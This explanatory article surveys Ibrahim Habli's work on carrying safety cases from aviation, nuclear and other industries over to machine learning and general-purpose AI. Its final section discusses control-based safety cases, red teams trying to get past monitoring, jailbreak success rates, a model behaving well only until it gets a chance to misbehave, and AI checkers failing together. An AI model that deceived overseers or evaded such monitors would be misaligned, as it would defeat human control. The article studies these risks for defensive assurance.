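# Ibrahim Habli on carrying safety cases from aviation and other industries over to AI

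## Safety cases in nuclear, rail, defence and aviation

Ibrahim Habli is Professor of Safety-Critical Systems at the University of York in England. He directs SAINTS, a £16 million doctoral programme in safe AI, and is research director of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership between the university and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. He argues that the safety case, which engineers in hazardous industries have used for decades to justify the safety of their systems, can carry over to AI if they adapt its methods. He said in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts*, "We don't need to reinvent the wheel."

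The usual definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for safety management. It describes "a structured argument, supported by evidence", for the claim that a system will be acceptably safe when people use it for a stated purpose in a stated environment. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) adopt this definition in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Nobody can show absolute safety, so "acceptably" commits the author to some threshold of tolerable risk. The environment, or operating context, covers the conditions, people and surroundings in which the system will be used. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Tim Kelly (2003) shows why a safety case must specify this context, using the example of a house brick, which no argument could prove safe in every possible use.

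### From rules to arguments

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the practice to the 1950s in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), so the starting date is slightly uncertain. The method then spread largely in response to other disasters. Offshore oil and gas took it up after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into Standard 00-56 in 1996 and later into its rules for ships, aircraft and land vehicles. High-rise housing is the latest sector to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

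Kelly points out that the companies involved in Piper Alpha and Clapham had safety standards and knew of the dangers, but had not shown that they had thought about safety systematically. Under the older, prescriptive regulation, nobody had asked them to. The regulator wrote detailed technical requirements, such as a construction code, and a company claimed safety by meeting them. Goal-based regulation remedies this by shifting the burden to the company. The regulator sets a goal, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, and the company chooses its own means and has to argue that they are enough. The reasoning is that the people who build and run a plant know it best, and that detailed codes soon go out of date in a fast-moving industry.

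Civil aviation software stayed closer to the prescriptive model. Its main guidance document, DO-178, lists objectives for planning, writing and checking code, with more objectives for software whose failure would do more damage. In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification*, Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid (2013) worked through how a developer would justify the software of an aircraft's wheel-braking system using DO-178 and using a safety case. With DO-178, the developer shows that the project has met the objectives. With a safety case, the developer starts from what the brakes could do wrong and argues from evidence that the software will not contribute to it. DO-178 leaves implicit why meeting its objectives should make this particular aircraft safe, while a safety case has to include that reasoning. They thought an explicit argument could explain why the evidence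 required by the guidance is sufficient for a particular system, and did not conclude that one approach should replace the other.

The less familiar a system is, the more argument its safety case needs. The Ministry of Defence published a simple model of this in 2007, the McDermid Square, named after Habli's York colleague John McDermid. A familiar solution to a familiar problem needs modest argument and evidence, while a new solution to a new problem needs much more of both, along with more independent scrutiny. Most uses of AI in safety-critical work need these higher levels of argument, evidence and scrutiny.

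### Goal Structuring Notation

Early safety cases were mostly prose, often poorly written. Kelly reports cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and almost nothing to connect them to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. Researchers at York first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday reasoning directly. But according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, industrial users wanted to lay out their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the group combined Toulmin's ideas with the goal hierarchies that software engineers use for requirements. This became Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, a diagram language for safety cases. By 2013 the software firm Adelard was reporting that 75% of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

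In a GSN diagram, a goal is a claim that is either true or false. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and a solution points to a piece of evidence. Context defines a claim's terms and where the claim applies, an assumption is something the argument takes as true without support, and a justification gives the reason for choosing a particular claim or strategy. One kind of arrow means "supported by" and another "in the context of", and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support. Engineers can save a successful structure as an argument pattern, a template they fill in for each new system, although Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little published evidence that organisations reuse each other's patterns.

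Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through an insulin pump. A syringe pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, makes a smaller example. Its main hazard, or potential source of harm, is a wrong dose rate. With invented figures, the argument might run as follows:

- Top goal: the pump is acceptably safe for giving morphine to adults on a hospital ward.
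- Context: "the pump" means one model with one version of its software; "acceptably safe" means that the maker has reduced every risk as low as reasonably practicable; trained nurses set the rate.
- Strategy: argue over each hazard in the maker's hazard log. For a wrong dose rate, argue over the ways in which it could reach the patient.
  - Sub-goal: the pump refuses any rate above the hospital's limit for morphine. Evidence: results of tests with entries below, at and above the limit.
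  - Sub-goal: the motor delivers within 5% of the set rate. Evidence: bench measurements at twenty rates.
  - Sub-goal: if delivery drifts further than that, a separate sensor stops the pump within ten seconds. Evidence: tests in which engineers force the motor to run fast.
- Assumption: the pharmacy filled the syringe at the concentration on the label.

If the assumption is false, the pump delivers the wrong dose even at the right rate, and none of the three sub-goals covers that error. Because the assumption is written down, the hospital knows what it has to check for itself. The context also limits the argument, which no longer supports the top goal if the pump goes home with a patient whose relatives operate it. A reviewer can also find a gap in this argument within a minute or so. If a nurse enters 2 instead of 1, the rate may still be under the limit, so the motor will run at that rate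 and the sensor will detect no fault. The maker needs another sub-goal to cover this mistake, and perhaps a change to the pump.

The argument so far concerns the pump. A separate confidence argument addresses whether the bench measurements should be believed. The safety case's author puts a marker, called an assurance claim point, on the link between the measurements and the 5% claim. The marker leads to the confidence argument that the engineers calibrated their scales, that the twenty rates span those used on wards, and that someone outside the design team repeated the tests. Calibrating the scales makes the 5% figure more credible without making the pump safer. Hawkins wants to keep the two kinds of argument separate because cases that mix them grow long and rambling, and readers lose sight of the risks. The third version of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) was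 the first to include these markers, along with a way to draw objections into the diagram. The SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, produced the standard with Habli among the contributors.

### Putting a number on confidence

Denney, Pai and Habli (2011) pointed out in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* that a regulator who reads a confidence argument is using one qualitative argument to judge another. They proposed quantifying confidence with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which the probabilities of each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it.

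Their example came from an experimental drone at NASA's Ames Research Center. The claim was that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. It rested on three sub-claims: the air-data probe sends correct readings, the specification is right, and the code implements the specification. The evidence was of several kinds, as it usually is: sensor datasheets, wind-tunnel measurements, a design-team review and a computer-generated proof about the code.

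In the network each of these becomes a node with five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, and each level covers a fifth of the scale from 0 to 1. For a piece of evidence the engineers enter a bell curve cut off at both ends of that scale. Its mean is their confidence in the evidence, and its variance expresses how far they trust that figure. The wind-tunnel calibration had a confidence level of 90%, which gave a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.05. The proof of the code received the same two values, this time from expert judgment. Nodes higher up take a weighted average of the nodes below. If P is confidence in the proof and S is confidence in the specification, each with a weight of 100, then confidence that the whole computation is correct has

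mean = (100P + 100S) / 200, and variance = 1 / (100 + 100) = 0.005.

The averaging is questionable, because a proof that the code faithfully implements a wrong formula does not make the answer right. If P is 0.9 and S only 0.5, averaging gives 0.7, but one would expect the weaker figure to dominate. Denney and colleagues themselves said that the weights, the network's structure and its independence assumptions still needed justification, and they meant the numbers to supplement the qualitative argument, not to replace it. Nesic, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A Probabilistic Model of Belief in Safety Cases*, later derived a different model and tried it on scenarios where earlier methods give unrealistic values. Habli has also become less enthusiastic about this work. In 2021 he, Alexander and Hawkins listed confidence measurement among several busy research areas that had brought no new theoretical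 understanding of safety cases.

### What six industries had learned

In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) asked what healthcare could learn from industries that already used safety cases. They drew on the study behind the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, which covered cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Between January and March 2011, an expert in each industry wrote a rapid review of its literature to a common template. Two other experts cross-checked each review, and people from industry and healthcare then discussed the findings at a workshop.

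Where regulators demanded safety cases and defined them clearly, companies learned to produce explicit, structured arguments. Accidents created political pressure for safety cases, but a flexible regime also suited industries that were becoming more fragmented and more dependent on new technology. Firms struggled to interpret "reasonably practicable", and some regulators had as little experience of judging safety cases as companies had of writing them. Inexperience on either side could lead to bloated cases that existed mainly to satisfy the rules. In the best practice, operators kept the safety case up to date, an idea that Habli and others later developed into the dynamic safety case.

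Sujan and colleagues suggested that hospitals use safety cases to set out risks, not as a regulatory tool for proving acceptable safety, because safety management was less mature in healthcare than in the other industries. Habli and his co-authors had therefore already advised one new sector against copying the whole of the established regulatory model. The review looked only at areas where safety cases already played an important part, so it is a good record of practice but has nothing to compare that practice with. The authors said that research on effectiveness and cost was still missing.

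### Whether safety cases work

The best-known failure of a safety case concerns a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as Hawkins quotes him. It was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and he judged it to be essentially paperwork. But he also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. Supporters of the method like to cite that conclusion, though it is one man's judgment about one accident. It is less well documented than the failure itself, which shows that an organisation can go through the whole procedure and learn nothing about its own aircraft.

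Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer and the most prominent critic of safety cases, thinks the method itself is flawed, not only its execution. She argues that people who set out to show a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook other evidence. Companies also often write the safety case after the design is finished, when it is too late to change the design. She thinks regulators have little evidence that the approach works.

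Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss part of this, since good practice does not leave the safety case to the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. They also largely agree with her about the evidence, writing that "the evidence base for the value of safety cases is poor". Habli has not taken that back since. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues write that industries adopt safety cases on "face validity", meaning that the method looks as if it ought to work. Their defence is that critics mistake the document for the method. They suggest that the greatest strength of a safety case is the way of thinking behind it, in which engineers deal with safety early, continually and in the open.

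This is plausible, and anyone who has found the flaw in the syringe pump argument has experienced it on a small scale. It is also hard to test, because if every failed safety case is blamed on its writers lacking the right mindset, no failure can count against the method.

In *An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins warn that without better evidence their field risks "a crisis of legitimacy". Safety cases certainly have some effect, if only because they use up money that could have gone on other safety work, so the paper asks whether they do more good than alternatives such as strict and detailed standards for each industry, and by what mechanism. Habli and his colleagues want researchers to write down rival accounts of how a safety case changes what engineers understand and do, including unflattering ones, and then see which fits what happens in real projects.

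They sketch one such study, on airborne software, which would compare a GSN safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the standard DO-178C paperwork. Surveys, interviews and observation would show whether engineers better understood how software failures lead to hazards, and safety reports over five years of operation would show whether there were fewer incidents. They hypothesise that a more rigorous argument would make very little difference for conventional wheel-braking software in a piloted aircraft, and that it would reduce incidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. Habli's case for AI depends heavily on something like the second hypothesis, which was unproven in 2021. They admit that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it, and they expect case studies of single projects to be more practical.

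THIS Institute's *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* describes an evaluation of the Safer Clinical Systems programme, which from 2011 to 2016 made the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the routes that patients take through care. The people involved saw potential value in the approach, but the evaluators judged it "fraught with challenge" and thought it showed the limits of bringing safety practices into healthcare from other sectors. One difficulty they reported was that once a safety case had identified a risk, senior managers had to decide whether to spend money on it or on problems that had already hurt patients.

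## Trained models with a single purpose, 2015 to 2022

The argument for the syringe pump depends on whether engineers can write down what the pump should do, trace its behaviour to parts and code they understand, and rely on the pump on the ward staying like the one they tested. Machine learning makes all three harder. Between 2015 and 2022 Habli worked with several groups of colleagues on ways to address these problems, mainly for purpose-specific models, which developers train and test for one defined task such as spotting pedestrians or recommending a drug dose.

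### Unwritten intentions

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. It traces the gap to surroundings too complex and changeable to describe in full, to the complexity of the system itself, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. For example, a driver who meets an obstacle in the lane may cross a solid line to get round it, although the traffic rules forbid this. Nobody has to write that judgment down for a human driver, but the designers of a driverless car have to settle it in advance, along with many other cases, some of which they may not think of.

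Machine learning lets developers supply examples instead of rules, so the data can replace part of the specification. Burton and colleagues argue that this replaces the difficulty of describing the right behaviour with that of showing that the model has learned it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, accept that machine learning is appealing partly because developers don't have to specify behaviour fully. But safety incidents are rare, so ordinary data may contain few examples of them, and developers still need concrete requirements to test against.

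One of the cases in *Mind the Gaps* is the AI Clinician, a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its designers want it to help doctors cure patients, but they could specify only a preference for actions that probably move a patient towards higher-scoring states. The model works only from the electronic patient record, so it may recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

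Most of the fixes that Burton and colleagues describe for cars narrow the task. Manufacturers confine a car to certain stretches of motorway or mapped city districts, limit what the learned components can affect, and keep a human driver ready to take over. These measures make the car less useful or more expensive. Burton and colleagues expect manufacturers to relax the limits as they gather evidence from the road.

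### Opaque models

When conventional software fails a test, an engineer can usually find the faulty code or requirement, but a trained neural network has no equivalent place to look. Burton and colleagues give the example of a classifier that puts the chance of a pedestrian in part of a video frame at 83%. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it puts the chance of a pedestrian at 26% and of a road sign at 67%. Developers can retrain the model on more images, but they can't easily say which step went wrong or show that they have corrected it.

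The evidence in a safety case for such a model therefore has to come from the data, the training process, the tests and the safeguards around it, rather than from an account of how the model reaches its answers. AMLAS is the York group's method for collecting that evidence.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Each stage produces evidence and has an argument pattern in GSN for explaining what that evidence supports. Developers go back to earlier stages when a later one exposes a problem. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate several stages with a self-driving car that has to detect people at a pedestrian crossing.

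Stage 1 sets the scope. Safety engineers work out how a detection failure could contribute to the hazard, which is a car driving into someone on the crossing. They then require the detection component to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. This system requirement would apply to any technology, whether or not it uses machine learning. It can be less demanding if another sensor or a human supervisor provides a backup.

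In stage 2 the developers translate this into requirements that they can measure on a model. The model draws a box around each pedestrian, and no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would contain the whole person. Positions must be correct to within 5 pixels, and the model must detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. For robustness, it must do so across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a car that meets them, to check that meeting them would make the crossing safe.

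Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one measure. For example, if 95% of the frames in a test contain no pedestrians, a model that never reports one has an accuracy of 95%.

Stage 3 turns the model requirements into demands on the data, of four kinds:

- Relevant: the images come from cameras mounted as they will be on the car, so aerial views of a road are no use.
- Complete: they cover the conditions of use, such as sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and urban street lighting.
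- Accurate: the people labelling the images follow a precise rule, for instance marking each pedestrian's position at the point of the body closest to the roadway.
- Balanced: no group or condition that matters is scarce. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%), although hospitals would use it for both sexes.

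Completeness quickly becomes hard to achieve. In another of their examples, a model has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Developers of most practical systems cannot cover every combination, so they have to record which ones are missing and argue that the gaps are tolerable.

The developers divide the data into three sets. They build the model with the first and test candidate models on the second. A separate team fills the third, the verification data, with difficult cases and keeps it hidden from the developers. If the developers could see those cases, they might fix the particular failures without fixing the wider weakness behind them.

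In stage 4 the developers train candidate models and log their choices, including why they picked one type of model over another. A decision tree may suit some medical predictions better than a neural network because clinicians can follow how it reached its result. Choosing a model people can follow is the method's most direct way to address opacity, but it isn't possible for every task, since analysing video images generally requires neural networks.

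Stage 5 is independent verification, by testing, mathematical proof or both. Proofs about neural networks can be hard to relate to real driving conditions. For example, a proof that one image's classification stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 gives little idea of how the model will perform in rain.

Stage 6 puts the model into the car on the assumption that it will sometimes be wrong. If the evidence of the model's performance covers only daylight, the car monitors the light and hands control back to a human driver when it fades. The car can also decide whether a pedestrian is present by taking the majority result from several consecutive frames. If a model were right in 80% of frames and its errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 94% of the time. This helps with flickering classifications like the one Burton and colleagues describe, but much less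 with a pedestrian whom the model misses in every frame.

AMLAS relies on indirect evidence rather than an explanation of the model's reasoning, and that evidence is only as good as the match between the verification data and the world. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that data alone can't guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. They also published the first version before the case studies they planned as validation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a later safety case, built with AMLAS, for a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the method calls for 34 separate pieces of evidence.

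### From the model to the whole system

Engineers using AMLAS start from the system's safety requirements and assume they are right. In 2022 the York group published a method for the whole system, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), in which engineers derive those requirements by analysing the system in its environment. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which borrows SACE's principles, describes it as an iterative method of eight stages for building an autonomous system's safety case.

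Suppose a satellite service has to identify 95% of active wildfires. The requirement applies to the orbit, the camera, the radio link and the people who receive the alerts, as well as to the model. With invented figures, if cloud and the gaps between passes hide 3% of fires, the model has to catch about 98% of the rest (0.95 / 0.97 = 0.979). If they hide 6%, no model can meet the requirement, and the service needs another satellite or sensors on the ground. SACE covers this reasoning about the whole service, and AMLAS applies once the model has its own target. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that at least three people agree on the label of each satellite image used to train a bush fire detector.

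SACE is meant for surroundings that are complex but known. Its users have to be able to say where the system will operate.

### Dynamic safety cases

Even a sound safety case can become out of date when traffic grows, staff find workarounds, or developers retrain the model. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli shows pages from a Boeing 757 handbook, first clean and then covered in pilots' notes, to illustrate how far practice can move from the documents.

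Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed the dynamic safety case in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an example from aviation. Habli's slides on the paper describe a cycle of four activities. Engineers first identify the weak points in the safety case's argument, where a claim rests on something uncertain, and tie each to a quantity they can measure in the system or its surroundings. They monitor these quantities along with maintenance records and incident reports. They analyse whether any quantity has crossed its threshold and how far confidence in the connected claims should change. Finally, they respond by changing the system, the safety case or both.

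Update rules, written in advance, connect the measurements to the argument. In one of Habli's examples, the argument assumes that traffic density stays below some limit. If density reaches the limit, the software removes the branch that depended on this assumption, and the claim above loses that support. In another, if confidence in a claim falls below a set value, the software gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence. Confidence could be calculated using Bayesian methods like those Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in 2011, now with data from operation. The earlier doubts about weights and independence would also apply.

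The idea has lasted, but later work has had to add detail. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the 2015 work with the concept but criticizes it for not explaining how to define the monitors, link a violation to the safety case or respond to it. Denney and Pai's *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) offers a more specific framework that connects safety measurements to the system's safeguards and its risk model. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), recent work by Denney and others uses counts of events in operation to revise earlier probabilities and detect drift. But Buysse, Tloul and colleagues report in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025) that practical applications remain scarce, ten years after the proposal.

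A monitor also measures only what someone thought to measure. Habli answers that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority. This argument is more convincing for airliners, which have decades of incident reports, than for a kind of system that has just entered service.

### The sepsis study

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), which Habli wrote with four co-authors, is the most complete worked example from this period. The team adapted a published model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model uses reinforcement learning, in which training favours actions that lead to higher rewards. It earned 15 points if a patient survived for 90 days and lost 15 if the patient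 died, and measures of organ failure and blood lactate provided further signals along the way. AMLAS focuses mainly on supervised learning, where developers label the right answers, so this work also tested the general approach on a different kind of model.

The team began by designing a procedure for the ward in which a doctor first chooses a dose, then sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers went through the procedure asking what would happen if someone omitted a step, did it late or did it wrongly. They found six hazards in giving vasopressors and pursued one, a sudden change between consecutive doses. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sharp drop in dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure and a sharp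 rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.

They listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked line to a nurse's miscalculation. Five were in the model's design and training, including its inputs, its reward and its loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise). Each of the five led to a specific requirement under a general one that sudden changes in the recommended dose be "close to clinician practice".

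The model chose between five levels of vasopressor, with median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The team counted a change of more than 0.75 between consecutive doses as hazardous. They then found the largest single change in the records of each of 2,160 test patients.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share of patients |
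|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

The original model's result is an example of under-specification. Doctors change these doses gradually, but the reward did not account for this. Burton and colleagues had noticed this inertia in clinicians' decisions and pointed out that the AI Clinician would lack it unless someone programmed it in.

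Jia and colleagues made two alterations. They gave the model a new input, the change in dose relative to the previous one, and they added a penalty to the loss function, which became:

loss = E[(target − Q)²] + λ₁ · max(|Q| − Q_thresh, 0) + λ₂ · max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

Q is the model's estimate of the future reward from giving a certain dose to a patient in a certain state. The first term is the average squared error of that estimate. The second, already in the original model, discourages extreme estimates. The third is new and depends on V_change, the recommended dose minus the previous dose. It is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the excess, and λ₂ sets the weight of that excess.

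With the median doses, only a jump between no drug and the highest dose triggers the penalty. That jump is 0.786, which exceeds the 0.75 threshold by 0.036. A jump from the lowest active dose to the highest is 0.746, so it is not penalized, although a patient would hardly notice the difference between the two jumps. The measured improvement therefore concerns only jumps between no drug and the highest dose.

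The modified model reduced the number of patients with such a jump by 77.5%. The team included this result in a GSN safety case for the whole ward procedure, which also relied on infusion pump alarms, staff training and the doctor's final decision. They marked the branches for intravenous fluid and for the other vasopressor hazards as undeveloped.

They also tried to make the model less opaque by training two simpler models, one to imitate it and one to imitate the clinicians, and comparing which inputs mattered most in each. Organ failure mattered most in both, which is medically sensible. But the simpler models predicted only whether a patient would receive a vasopressor, not how much, so they can't be used to explain why the original model selected a large dose rather than a small one.

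The study is a strong demonstration of method. The hazard analysis exposed a serious fault that a check of overall performance could have missed, and it led to a specific change in training. The study is much weaker as evidence that the model is safe. It is retrospective, and no patient received a dose because of it. Each patient's recorded condition at each step resulted from the doses clinicians had given, so nobody knows how patients would have fared on the model's doses. The study also used data from the same 2,160 patients to find the fault and to confirm the repair, whereas AMLAS calls for a final test on data the developers have not seen. Jia and colleagues present their analysis as a way to reduce risk before a clinical pilot, not as a replacement for one.

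The requirement itself is also open to question, because the team never said how close to clinician practice is close enough. They judged that the model met the requirement at 8%, nearly three times the clinicians' 3%. Closeness to clinician practice is only a proxy for safety. The team justified using machine learning partly because current sepsis treatment is suboptimal, and a model that copied clinicians perfectly would not improve it. In AMLAS, Habli and his co-authors warn that relying too heavily on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. *Mind the Gaps* adds that clinicians differ in how they treat sepsis and that a formal model of their decisions may misrepresent them.

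Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), again including Habli, used a different measure in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, used expert opinion and the literature to define four unsafe choices, and counted how often clinicians and the model made them. When a patient's blood pressure was very low, clinicians gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid 54% of the time. Clinicians made another unsafe choice equally often, giving no fluid to patients with low pressure in both the arteries and the central veins.

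If those choices were mistakes, clinician practice is a poor standard for a model. But Festor and colleagues think some were deliberate, perhaps because the patient was otherwise fairly well or near the end of life. If so, their own definitions label some sound decisions unsafe. The records don't contain enough information to tell whether the choices were mistakes or deliberate.

The team then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe choice, a figure they found by trial and error. Out of 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe choices, the original AI Clinician 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians. These counts come from the training data. The team left data management and deployment testing out of the project, and wrote that the tool still needed assessment in clinical use and the judgment of bedside practitioners.

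## General-purpose models and the BIG argument, 2023 to 2025

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Most of this definition comes from older safety engineering. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and people have to decide how much of it is acceptable, to whom, and in exchange for what. The words "the use of" are the important ones for AI, because Habli treats safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings, so the same model may be safe in one place and dangerous in another.

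Large language models, which can answer questions, write code or summarise a patient's notes, fit this definition badly. For a model that reads road signs, engineers can name a hazard, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and estimate how likely it is to hurt someone. Habli considers this hard but feasible. But developers of general-purpose models often deliberately leave the context unspecified, and the severity of an error depends on that context. A wrong drug dose is harmless in a short story but could kill someone if a nurse follows it. The likelihood of harm is just as uncertain, because it depends on what people ask and how far they trust the answers.

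The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know how a hospital will use it. The hospital supplies that context, but it usually can't examine the model or its training data well enough to estimate how often the answers will be wrong. Habli's example is an unsafe medication recommendation that originates in promotional material in the training text. Under-specification and opacity, which the York group had already met in purpose-specific models, are therefore harder to deal with in general-purpose ones.

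### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) named these two kinds of assessment in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Downstream safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a system in its context of use. Upstream safety concerns a general-purpose model's capabilities before anyone has decided how it will be used. For example, it covers whether the model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Developers assess upstream safety mainly through evaluations, which test what the model can do, and red teaming, in which experts try to make it misbehave.

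They use a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can use. In a factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the main protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

Engineers have tried before to assess components without a context. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 allows a "safety element out of context", and one of the three authors had advised on such a case, a flat electric motor. A manufacturer might put one motor on each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or use motors only at the back. Analysing all the possibilities was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so the motor case is a good reason to doubt that an upstream assessment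 could ever replace a downstream one.

The two kinds of assessment also involve very different failure rates. Traditional engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. In the upstream evaluations that McDermid and colleagues looked at, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) succeeded at rates in the "10s of percent". That seems very far from acceptable, but they add that what is acceptable depends on the context of use.

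The caveat matters because the million-to-one target covers all operations, while the jailbreak rate covers only deliberate attacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, 20% of attacks succeed, and one success in 1,000 leads to real harm. Then one conversation in 50 million leads to harm, which easily meets the target. But a service with a billion conversations a year would still cause 20 harms a year, which might be tolerable for minor frauds but not for chemical attacks.

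McDermid and colleagues notice a similar problem in Google DeepMind's safety framework, which at one level of protection called for a safety case for keeping incidents below a set number. For the gravest harms, any number above zero seems too many. They suggest defining an "incident" instead as a safeguard being triggered, at which point several others would still have to fail before anyone was hurt. This works only if the safeguards don't all fail together.

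### AI systems that vouch for each other

A common cause failure occurs when one underlying problem defeats several safeguards, as when a flood stops both a pump and its backup. McDermid and colleagues use the related term "common mode" for systems that fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software. They raise this problem in response to a proposal by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, for arguing that an advanced AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The proposal has four types of argument:

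- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A red team works out how someone might use it to cause one and designs test tasks that it would have to be able to do. The system fails these tasks even after developers train it specifically to pass them.
- Control: the system might be capable of causing a catastrophe, but monitoring and restrictions prevent it. A red team tries to get past them.
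- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended. Developers may have to show that it isn't behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave.
- Deference: AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as their systems become more powerful. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues thought that early safety cases would probably rely on inability arguments, and that the other three types still lacked well-established methods.

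Deference is therefore the argument for the most powerful systems, and McDermid and colleagues think it is also the most prone to common mode failure. Two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If developers adapt one underlying model both to do the work and to check it, a weakness in that model could affect both. As an invented example, suppose a model's own safeguards miss 1% of dangerous answers, and a second model that checks its answers also misses 1%. If their mistakes are unrelated, one dangerous answer in 10,000 gets past both. But if a tenth of each one's misses are the same answers, because of a shared gap in their training data, those answers (0.1% of all dangerous answers) always get past both. The remaining misses, if unrelated, add about 0.008%, so about 11 in 10,000 get through, eleven times as many as before.

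A checker with a different design and different training data would help, although developers of large models draw on much of the same internet text. McDermid and colleagues also make a less convincing comparison between deference and the halting problem, the proven impossibility of writing a program that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. A safety case needs only good evidence about one system, not a method that works for every possible system. Clymer and colleagues also require a separate argument that the advisers are trustworthy.

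McDermid and colleagues like the proposal's idea that, while developers present a safety case, a red team should present regulators with a "risk case" against it. This would also partly answer Leveson's objection about confirmation bias.

### Using upstream findings downstream

McDermid and colleagues also want upstream research to help engineers find hazards in particular systems. A common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Engineers go through a system's functions with a list of prompts, such as "omission" (something doesn't happen when it should) and "too much", and work out whether each deviation could occur and what harm it could do. Research on general-purpose models could add prompts based on the ways such models tend to fail.

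Distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in a model's training data, is one candidate. A general warning about it is of little use to an engineer, but for a self-driving car trained in France and sold in Germany, engineers can ask specific questions. Does Germany have signs that France does not? Do signs that look the same mean the same thing? Are they the same size? If a German sign is smaller, the car may recognise it later and have less room to brake, and engineers can write a safety requirement for that.

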